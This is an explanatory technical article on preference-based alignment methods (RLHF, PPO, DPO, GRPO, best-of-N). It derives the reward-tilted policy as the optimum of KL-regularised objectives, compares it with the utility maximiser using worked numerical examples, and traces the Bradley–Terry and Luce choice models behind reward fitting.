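# What preference-based alignment aims to return: reward-tilted policies and utility maximisers

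## What does preference-based alignment start from, and what could it return?

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A model that has only been pretrained continues text as its training corpus would, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer.

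The best-known member of the family is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a version of GPT-2 that continued stories and summarised articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

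It is less clear what the finished model should be. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect training, the aim could be a model that still gives a range of answers, with good ones more frequent than before, or one that gives the best answer every time. Both policies fit the way people describe these methods.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt, x, is the text that a user submits, and a response, y, is the text that comes back. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampling procedure draws one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore amounts to a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, written π(y|x).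 The same prompt can produce different responses, so the quality of a policy has to be an average over the responses it might return.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. In most versions of the method, it is a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the demonstration set held about 13,000 training prompts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the reference as a frozen copy of either the fine-tuned model or the pretrained one. Freezing it gives developers a fixed point from which to measure how far the policy moves during training.

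### Comparisons and the fitted reward

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ones, and experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. They therefore showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

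The answers are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, after a screening test and detailed instructions. A model of how people compare responses therefore has to leave room for chance, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It starts from a latent utility, u(y), an unobserved number for how good a response is. The probability that a person prefers y to y' is then

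P(y preferred to y') = σ(s(u(y) − u(y'))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The choice sharpness, s, sets how decisively comparisons follow utilities. Take s = 1 and a response that is better by one unit of utility: the person picks it with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the gap is two units, the probability rises to 0.88, and if the two responses are equally good it is 0.50. With s = 5, a gap of one unit already gives 0.993. (Some papers, among them Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write β for the sharpness. Here β has another job, below.)

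These numbers can be roughly compared with the agreement rate. If two labelers share the same utilities and choose independently, each picking the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.73, they would agree only 61% of the time. Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to p of about 0.84, or a utility gap of about 1.6 when s = 1. Real pairs have gaps of all sizes and real labelers do not share one set of utilities, so these figures only give a sense of scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives a likelihood that is easy to work with, and its noise has to account for fatigue, ambiguous instructions and honest disagreement. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the model is not a claim that human values are a single number with logistic noise.

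Developers never see u. What they can do is train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, the fitted reward r̂(x,y). For each comparison the training loss is

−log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit below. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, which pushes the scores towards the values that best account for the choices people made. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

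The fitted reward is an estimate, and in that early case it was not very accurate. When the InstructGPT team split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, so much of the error may come from the labels rather than the fit. The basic set-up is simpler if we ignore this error and suppose that the reward is exactly right, r = u.

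### A measure of distance from the reference

The last ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and the reference policy, at a given prompt, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

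If the reference policy gives each of two responses probability 0.5, and training changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats, the unit used when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives the first response has a larger divergence, log 2 = 0.693. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping the 0.8/0.2 policy and the reference changes the divergence from 0.193 to 0.223. The divergence is infinite if a policy gives any probability to a response to which the reference gives zero probability.

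The numbers are larger for real text. In their story-continuation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for one style and 10 for another. A policy that keeps only some of the reference's responses, in their old proportions, has a divergence of −log q, where q is the total probability the reference gave to those responses. So 6 nats is like keeping only the favourite one in 400 responses, and 10 nats is like keeping one in 22,000, which means a policy "close to the reference" can still differ from it considerably.

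### The pipeline

With these pieces the usual method takes three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, mostly from the reference policy, and ask people which they prefer.
2. Fit a reward. They train the reward model on those comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption.
3. Shift the policy. Starting from the reference policy, they use reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more probable, and charge the policy for moving away from where it began.

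Published descriptions often divide the same process into three steps differently. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they put fine-tuning on demonstrations first and combine the comparisons and the reward model in the second step. The process also does not always end after one pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

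In the third step, the quantity that training tries to raise is

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The penalty weight, β, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. A smaller β allows the policy to move further from the reference to increase reward. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to have variance 1 over the reference policy's responses.

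They included the penalty for three reasons. It keeps some randomness in the policy, and it stops the policy from drifting towards kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on, where the scores mean little. In the style experiments it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. Without any such constraint, they note, optimising their sentiment score would lead to incoherent text.

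The penalty has another effect, which occurs even if the reward is correct. A policy that always gave the highest-reward response y would incur a penalty of −β log π_ref(y|x), which is large if the reference policy rarely gives that response. So the policy that maximises J usually leaves some probability on lower-scoring responses, because removing them would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward.

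### Three responses, two targets

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and only three responses are possible. Response A is a generic list of things to check, response B names the bug, and response C names the bug and gives a working fix. The reference policy mostly produces A.

| Response | Reference probability | Utility | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.00 |
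| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The last column sums to 0.35, the reference policy's expected utility. With s = 1, a person picks B over A with probability 0.73, C over B with probability 0.73, and C over A with probability 0.88. If developers draw both members of each pair independently from the reference policy, only 9.5% of pairs compare C with A or B.

Two policies are natural candidates for what training on this prompt should return. The reward-tilted policy is the distribution that maximises J, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so the results sum to 1. The utility maximiser always returns a response with the highest latent utility among those the reference policy can produce, which here is C.

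Theorists use regret to judge how well a method has done. A policy's regret is the best achievable score under a chosen scoring rule minus the policy's own score. Zero regret means that no available policy scores higher under that rule, but the policy may still do badly under a different one.

In the three-response example, the choice of objective changes which policy ranks higher. When the reward equals the utility, a policy that always answers C has an expected utility of 2 and zero regret, while the untrained reference policy has an expected utility of 0.35 and a regret of 1.65. Under J with β = 1, the reference policy incurs no penalty and still scores 0.35, but always answering C incurs a penalty of log 20, about 3.00, and scores −1.00. J therefore ranks the model that mostly gives generic checklists above the one that always fixes the bug, even though the reward is exactly right.

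The value of β determines which policy ranks higher. Always answering C scores 2 − 3.00β, which exceeds the reference's 0.35 only when β is below about 0.55. At β = 0.1 it scores 1.70, well above the reference. Both rankings are arithmetically correct, but whether both reflect what people want from the model is a separate question.

Both standards appear in the theory of these methods. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, compares two kinds of regret. The first measures whether training has recovered the whole penalised distribution, and the second measures only whether the fitted reward ranks the right response first. A method can pass the second test and fail the first, since a reward model may rank C on top but get the gaps between the scores wrong. Gölz and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the highest average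 utility that any policy could reach within a set KL distance of the reference by the average utility that the trained policy delivers. The KL limit determines which policies count as achievable, but utility alone determines which of them is best.

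## What is the reward-tilted policy, and which training methods aim at it?

The regularised value J(π) trades off expected reward against divergence from the reference policy. Algebra shows that, for any reward and any β above zero, a policy scores higher on J the closer it is in KL divergence to a single distribution, the reward-tilted policy. Several of the usual training methods have this distribution as their exact optimum. Others only approximate it, and developers who set β to zero are aiming at a different target.

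### From the penalty to the tilt

Fix a prompt, leave x out of the notation, and write the divergence in full:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums merge:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This is nearly −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z, the normaliser:

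Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing each term by Z gives the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now put Z π*(y) in the denominator. The factor log Z comes out of the sum, because the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the second term. That term is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. Therefore π* is the unique maximiser of J, and the maximum is β log Z.

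The result is much older than language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted form to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. The tilted form also has a Bayesian interpretation, with the reference policy as the prior.

For the user with the crashing program, with r = u and β = 1, the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(utility) | Product | Tilted probability |
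|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, generic checklist | 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| B, names the bug | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.389 |
| C, names and fixes it | 0.05 | 7.389 | 0.369 | 0.211 |

The products sum to Z = 1.749, so the highest attainable J is log 1.749 = 0.559. The identity also explains the odd ranking in the first section, where the untrained reference policy scored 0.35 on J and a policy that always answers C scored −1.00. The reference is 0.209 nats from π*, and always answering C is 1.555 nats from it. Subtracting each distance from 0.559 gives the corresponding score.

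### How the tilt behaves

Z cancels when one tilted probability is divided by another, which leaves a simple rule for the odds of two responses:

π*(y)/π*(y') = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] × exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β).

A response that is less probable than another under the reference policy needs a higher reward to become equally probable under the tilted policy. The reference policy makes A 14 times as probable as C, so C needs a reward advantage of β log 14, or about 2.64β, to match A. Its advantage is 2, so A stays more probable at β = 1, and C becomes more probable once β falls below about 0.76.

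A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the tilted policy, however large its finite reward, because tilting multiplies the reference probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes this point about OAPL, a recent training method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference. Such a target can keep or reweight the kinds of response already present in the reference, but cannot add new ones. Exact zeros are unusual because language models normally give every token some probability, but very small probabilities are common. A response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of 13.8β over all the others before it has half of the probability under the tilted policy.

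Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies every product and their sum by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of a fitted reward therefore does not affect the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states in two lemmas that rewards that differ by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. The scale of the reward does affect the policy, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

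The value of β decides how far the tilt moves.

| β | A | B | C | Expected utility | Divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.283 | 0.069 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 1.97 | 2.79 |
| near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

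As β grows, the reward-tilted policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward response among those the reference policy can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, as when every correct answer to a task earns the same reward, the limit divides the probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

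All of this holds even when the reward is a poor one. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider a model that uses its own log-probability as the reward. The tilt then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1 in the example, the probability of the checklist rises from 0.70 to 0.88 and that of the working fix falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

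The exponential form depends on the order of the two distributions in the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also gives the optimum for a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the usual order. It is β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1 the example gives A 0.331, B 0.225 and C 0.444. C's probability is more than twice what the ordinary tilt gives it, and B's falls below its reference probability even though its reward is above the average under the reference policy. The same paper covers penalties towards several reference policies at once, in the usual order. The optimum is then an exponential tilt of their weighted geometric mean, so a response gets zero probability if any one reference gives it zero probability.

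### A penalty or a budget

Some researchers maximise reward within a fixed limit on the divergence instead of using a penalty weight. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sets a limit of K nats, averaged over prompts. The solutions are the same family of policies. Suppose the tilt for some β has a divergence of exactly K. Any other policy within the limit has a J no higher than the tilt's and a penalty no larger, so its expected reward cannot be higher either. In the example, a limit of 1.11 nats has the same solution as β = 0.5, and a limit of 3.00 nats or more lets the policy always answer C.

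Ziegler and colleagues in effect set a budget when they adjusted training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats. Aouad and colleagues set a budget for the average divergence across prompts, so a single β applies to all prompts and the divergence differs between them. It tends to be larger for prompts whose responses vary widely in reward.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, a policy that diverges from the reference policy by K nats can raise expected reward by at most R√(K/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard inequality behind this bound to one sampling method, but the argument holds for any policy. For the tilt at β = 1, with R = 2 and K = 0.25, the bound is 0.71 and the actual gain is 0.46.

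### Why the formula is not enough

Computing π* directly from its formula, without training, is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different responses of 100 tokens each.

The problem remains when the response is built token by token. Under the tilt, the probability of the next token is proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible continuations from that token. The calculation has to include these continuations because a token that looks harmless may lead mostly to bad ones. Tomihari and Sato prove a version of this for the self-rewarding model. Raising each token's probability to a power takes little compute, but it does not in general reproduce the tilt over whole responses, because the correction depends on how varied the continuations are.

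So the methods below all find some way around computing Z.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of the original pipeline. The current model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. The code then subtracts β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) from the score. The update makes the answer's tokens more probable if the penalised score is higher than a second network predicted, and less probable if it is lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the policy that generated the batch.

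The subtracted term averages to β KL(π‖π_ref) over answers drawn from π, so the average penalised score is J. A PPO run that found the exact maximum of J would return the tilted policy.

Rafailov and colleagues use the identity to explain why PPO can be unstable. Maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from π*, and in that form the objective contains a β log Z term for each prompt. The term does not affect the optimum, but without it or another baseline the gradient estimates can be very noisy, because low rewards on a hard prompt make even good answers look bad. PPO's value network can supply the baseline, but it is also hard to train.

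### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its starting point is the closed form, read backwards. Take the logarithm of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Any reward can therefore be expressed through its own optimal policy, apart from the unknown Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. With s = 1, the probability that a person prefers y to y' is

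σ(β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y')/π_ref(y'))).

The last step is to replace π* with the model in training and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

This is the reward model's loss from the first section with r̂ replaced by β log(π/π_ref), so fitting the policy also fits the reward model it defines.

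The example confirms this. At β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.211/0.05) = 1.44 for C and log(0.400/0.70) = −0.56 for A. The difference, 2.00, is the utility gap between the two responses, and people pick C over A with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the substitution loses no generality. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one makes Z equal to 1, and the log-ratio gives that one. They also show that the gradient raises the probability of the chosen response in each comparison and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on each comparison is larger the more wrongly the model's implied reward ranks the pair. Without this weight, training could make the model degenerate.

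The tilted policy is the minimiser of the DPO loss when there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model and link every response to every other. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives the tilted policy as the target of both PPO-based RLHF and DPO.

PPO and DPO both aim at the reward-tilted policy, but only DPO requires comparisons that link every response. Without them, its loss can have other minimisers. If the data only compare A with B, for example, the loss fixes the odds between those two and leaves C's probability free. A policy with A at 0.507, B at 0.493 and C at zero then has the same DPO loss as the tilted policy, although its J is 0.32 and the tilted policy's is 0.56.

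### Best-of-N and soft best-of-N

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its responses. Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward, and returns the top one. Soft best-of-N also draws and scores N responses, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β).

| Method, with β = 1 where it applies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
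| Tilted policy | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.574 | 0.185 |
| Soft best-of-4 | 0.509 | 0.370 | 0.121 |

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. If C's utility were 20 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return C 18.5% of the time, while the tilt would almost always return it. So best-of-N cannot equal the tilt in general, and it gets slightly less reward at the same divergence from the reference. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.46 nats and an expected utility of 0.95, while the tilt with the same divergence (β ≈ 0.76) has an expected utility of 0.99.

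The gap is small here, and there is some theoretical reason to expect that. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-N approaches the tilt asymptotically under simplifying assumptions, along with later work showing that this need not hold at finite N. Best-of-N's divergence from the reference is also limited for a given N. Aminian and colleagues quote an upper bound of log N − 1 + 1/N, so matching the 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' second style experiment would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

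Soft best-of-N converges to the reward-tilted policy as N grows. Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed that its divergence from that policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and Wang and colleagues build on this result. Soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N as β goes to zero, and it is the reference policy when N = 1.

How large N has to be depends on how rare the good responses are. A selection rule can return C only if C is among the N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.95^N. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives C a probability of 21%, and matching that takes at least 5 draws. At β = 0.2, it gives C 97%, and matching that takes at least 67. The developer has to draw these samples again for every request, whereas PPO and DPO do their extra computation during training. If the reward is faulty, more draws can even make the answers worse, as a later section discusses.

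### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used to train R1 and later models. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The group average replaces PPO's second network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) both explain that GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

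Whether the optimum is still the tilt turns on details of the code. To see this, treat a whole response as one choice and ignore the clipping and the scaling by length. Subtracting the group average does not change the average direction of the update, so the reward part pulls the policy just as J does. (It does shrink that part a little. In a group of 8 the effect is as if β were 14% larger.)

The penalty part is less straightforward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the divergence from each sampled response as

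π_ref(y)/π(y) − log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) − 1.

Over responses drawn from π, this averages to KL(π‖π_ref), the intended penalty. But the code differentiates the expression while treating the sampled responses as fixed, which gives the gradient (1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y). Averaged over π, the first term vanishes and the second leaves −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). On this reasoning, the exact optimum at β = 1 is the policy that gives C 0.444 and B 0.225, not the reward-tilted policy.

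*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the same fault made training unstable. When a token was much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, the old estimator gave a very large weight to making it more likely. Multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the current policy to the policy that generated the sample makes the gradient unbiased. In the one-choice setting, this restores the reward-tilted policy as the optimum.

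The two DeepSeek reports also differ in how they compute the advantage. The earlier one subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the effective penalty weight β times that standard deviation, so training pushes the policy as hard on a prompt whose responses all score about the same as on one whose scores differ a lot. *DeepSeek-V3.2* only subtracts the average, which keeps the effective weight the same for every prompt in a domain.

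For responses of many tokens, even the corrected version only approximates the reward-tilted policy. This is because putting the penalty in the loss penalises each token only for its own divergence, whereas putting it in the reward also penalises early tokens for the later divergence they lead to.

### Who still uses the penalty

Recent training reports differ on how strong the penalty should be, and some leave it out. *DeepSeek-R1* keeps it but periodically replaces the reference policy with the latest one, so the target changes during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines training on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in one stage, and reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could improve performance. When the penalty varies by domain, no single β defines the policy that training aims at.

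Smaller projects have gone further and trained without the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removes both the penalty and the reference model. The stated reason is that two H100 processors could not hold both models in memory. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with external tools, includes the penalty in its loss but lists its coefficient as 0.0. It relies on clipping to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but clipping compares the model with the policy that generated the current batch, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large deviation from the reference. *DeepTool* writes out its loss for the case of one update per batch, where the ratio of the probabilities under the model and the batch-generating policy is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

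*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason for caution about dropping the penalty. In controlled tests that trained models from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each attempt, GRPO without the penalty collapsed, and its error rose as training continued. A penalty weight of 0.04 prevented this. However, the tests had no separate reference model, so the penalty was on divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch. That penalty limits how far the policy moves at each step but does not determine where it ends up, so the collapse is evidence about the stability of training and gives little reason to prefer one target over another.

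These reports are too few to show what most developers do. Their clearest cases for omitting the penalty concern mathematics and science, where a program can often check the answer. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is easier to exploit than such a program. Still, the stated reasons concern memory, stability and performance, not which distribution of answers the finished model should have.

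The target does change at β = 0, where J is expected reward and any policy that returns only highest-reward responses maximises it. If the reward equals the latent utility and one response is best, the policy that always returns that response is the utility maximiser. If responses tie for the highest reward, the objective no longer has a unique optimum.

On a mathematics problem, a model might find an elementary proof with probability 0.08, a geometric proof with probability 0.02, and otherwise be wrong. Correct proofs earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With a tiny positive β, the reward-tilted policy gives the two proofs in the ratio 4 to 1. With β at exactly zero, every mixture of the two is equally good, including one that never gives the geometric proof. Which mixture a developer gets depends on the starting point, the learning rate and when training stops.

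### The optimum and the end of training

Everything so far describes what a method would return if it optimised its objective perfectly. Actual training stops after a finite number of updates, and the network shares its parameters across all prompts. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that treating the result of post-training as an exponential tilt is a simplifying assumption.

Sampling is one reason PPO and GRPO can miss the reward-tilted policy, since they learn only from responses that the current model produces. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 20β above all the others. The reward-tilted policy gives it a probability of 99.8%. But there is a 90% chance that it never appears in 100,000 samples from the reference policy, in which case a run of that length would get no reward signal favouring it.

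Training without a penalty may also end near a tilted policy if the developer stops it early enough. The natural gradient is an idealised form of policy-gradient training that measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution. If it starts from the reference policy and runs without a penalty, then after time t it is exactly at the tilted policy with β = 1/t. Ordinary gradients do not follow this path exactly. In the example of the two proofs, they favour the more common one, so its lead grows beyond 4 to 1.

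Rafailov and colleagues provide some direct evidence that training can fall short of the optimum. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and measured reward and divergence throughout 22 runs of several methods. The reward-tilted policies have the highest possible reward at every divergence, so if PPO and DPO both reached their shared optimum, they would earn the same reward at the same divergence. DPO earned more than PPO at every divergence, so PPO must have fallen short. Errors in a fitted reward cannot explain this, because PPO did worse even when it was given the classifier's own scores. The result is good evidence that methods with the same objective can produce different policies, but weak evidence that DPO optimises better in general, because the comparison covers only one simple task and a small model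 and comes from the inventors of DPO.

The way developers sample from the trained model can also affect its answers. In the same researchers' summarisation test, PPO did best at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the most probable next token. Lowering the temperature differs from training with a smaller β because it sharpens the influence of the reference policy as well as that of the reward. In the crash example at β = 1, the most probable response under the exact tilt is still A, so always returning the most probable response would give the user the generic checklist every time.

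## What is latent utility, and what would maximising it return?

In the crash example, the utility maximiser always gives response C, the working fix, whatever the value of β. It is defined by the latent utility u, which nobody observes. Statisticians, psychologists and economists arrived at this quantity in different ways and disagree about what it measures. Their disagreement matters more for the tilted policy, which depends on the gaps between utilities, than for the maximiser, which depends only on their order.

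### From worth to utility

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry did not start from utility. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasting many samples at once causes fatigue. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts, their 1952 model gives each item a positive number w, its worth, and sets the probability of choosing item i over item j at

w_i/(w_i + w_j).

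Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess in the 1920s, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at it. With w = exp(su), it becomes the logistic formula used to fit reward models. At s = 1, the worths of A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. A worth only summarises how often people choose something, so calling its logarithm a utility adds a claim about why they choose it.

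The description can still be wrong. Bradley works through 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, whose estimated worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but both were compared with the other two, so the model can predict that people would pick the third over the fourth 62% of the time. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model on these data, and in Bradley's experience it usually fits data from food and consumer testing. When it doesn't fit, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack.

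### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a principle that implies the formula. Under this principle, when some options are removed from a set, the probabilities of choosing the remaining ones keep their ratios and are rescaled to sum to 1.

To prove this, let each option's worth be its probability of being chosen from the full set. By the axiom, the probability of choosing it from any smaller set is its worth divided by the total worth of that set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues also show that the worths are unique up to a common factor. At s = 1, a person choosing among all three responses picks A with probability 0.090, B with 0.245 and C with 0.665. Without C, the probability of B is 0.245/0.335 = 0.73, the same as in a direct comparison with A.

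When r = su and β = 1, the reward tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by the response's worth. If a person who follows Luce's axiom picks one draft from a very large pool sampled from the reference policy, the probability that they pick a given response equals its probability under the tilted policy. So at β = 1 the tilted policy reproduces the person's inconsistency as well as their preferences.

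The best-known objection to the axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Suppose people split evenly between any two of the three. The worths are then equal, and the axiom implies that each option gets a third of the choices when all three are on offer. More plausibly, half would still take the pony and a quarter would take each bicycle.

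This matters if labelers pick the best of three or more responses, which Kang's analysis includes. Suppose 55% of people prefer either bicycle to the pony. Pairwise comparisons rank both bicycles above the pony, but in a three-way choice the pony gets 45% and the bicycles split the rest, with 27.5% each, so a model fitted to those choices gives the pony the highest worth. Two paraphrases of a good answer could lose to a worse answer in the same way. Here the error changes which response the maximiser returns, and collecting pairwise comparisons instead avoids it.

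### Error or taste?

Luce's axiom does not explain why a person faced with the same two responses would choose differently the second time. Random utility models do. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested in 1927 that people draw a scale at random each time they choose and pick the option that comes highest on it. In McFadden's version, each option has a utility

U(y) = V(y) + ε(y),

where V is its mean and ε is random, and the person picks the option with the highest U. How often they pick one option over another depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread of the noise. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. McFadden reports that independent noise with the same distribution for every option gives Luce's probabilities exactly when that distribution is P(ε < t) = exp(−e^(−t)), now usually called the Gumbel distribution. Dividing this noise by s gives the Bradley–Terry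 model with choice sharpness s.

ε can be interpreted as error or as taste. If it is error, the person has a fixed utility for each response but sometimes misreads one or loses concentration. If it is taste, the person really does want a short answer today and a thorough one tomorrow. McFadden points out that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a series of different people, each with a fixed utility function. In Access Magazine he describes the population version, in which the attributes of the options, such as their costs, determine the point in the distribution of tastes at which people switch from one option to another.

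Choice frequencies alone cannot tell error from taste, but it helps to know who made each choice. In an example from 1952 that Bradley retells, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The pooled choices look like noise around near-indifference, with 8, 12 and 10 wins for the three diets. Yet one judge picked the first diet in only 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other picked it in 7 of 10. (Pooling people who disagree has further consequences for both targets, which a later section covers.)

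If the noise is error, C is the best response and every choice of A or B over it is a mistake. If the noise is taste, about a third of people choosing among all three responses prefer A or B at that moment. C still has the highest average utility, because the noise has the same average for every response. At s = 1, a system that knew each person's momentary taste could gain an average of 0.41 units of utility over always answering C. A policy cannot get this gain by varying its answers at random, because the random draw is unrelated to the person's taste. It needs information about that taste, for example from a clarifying question.

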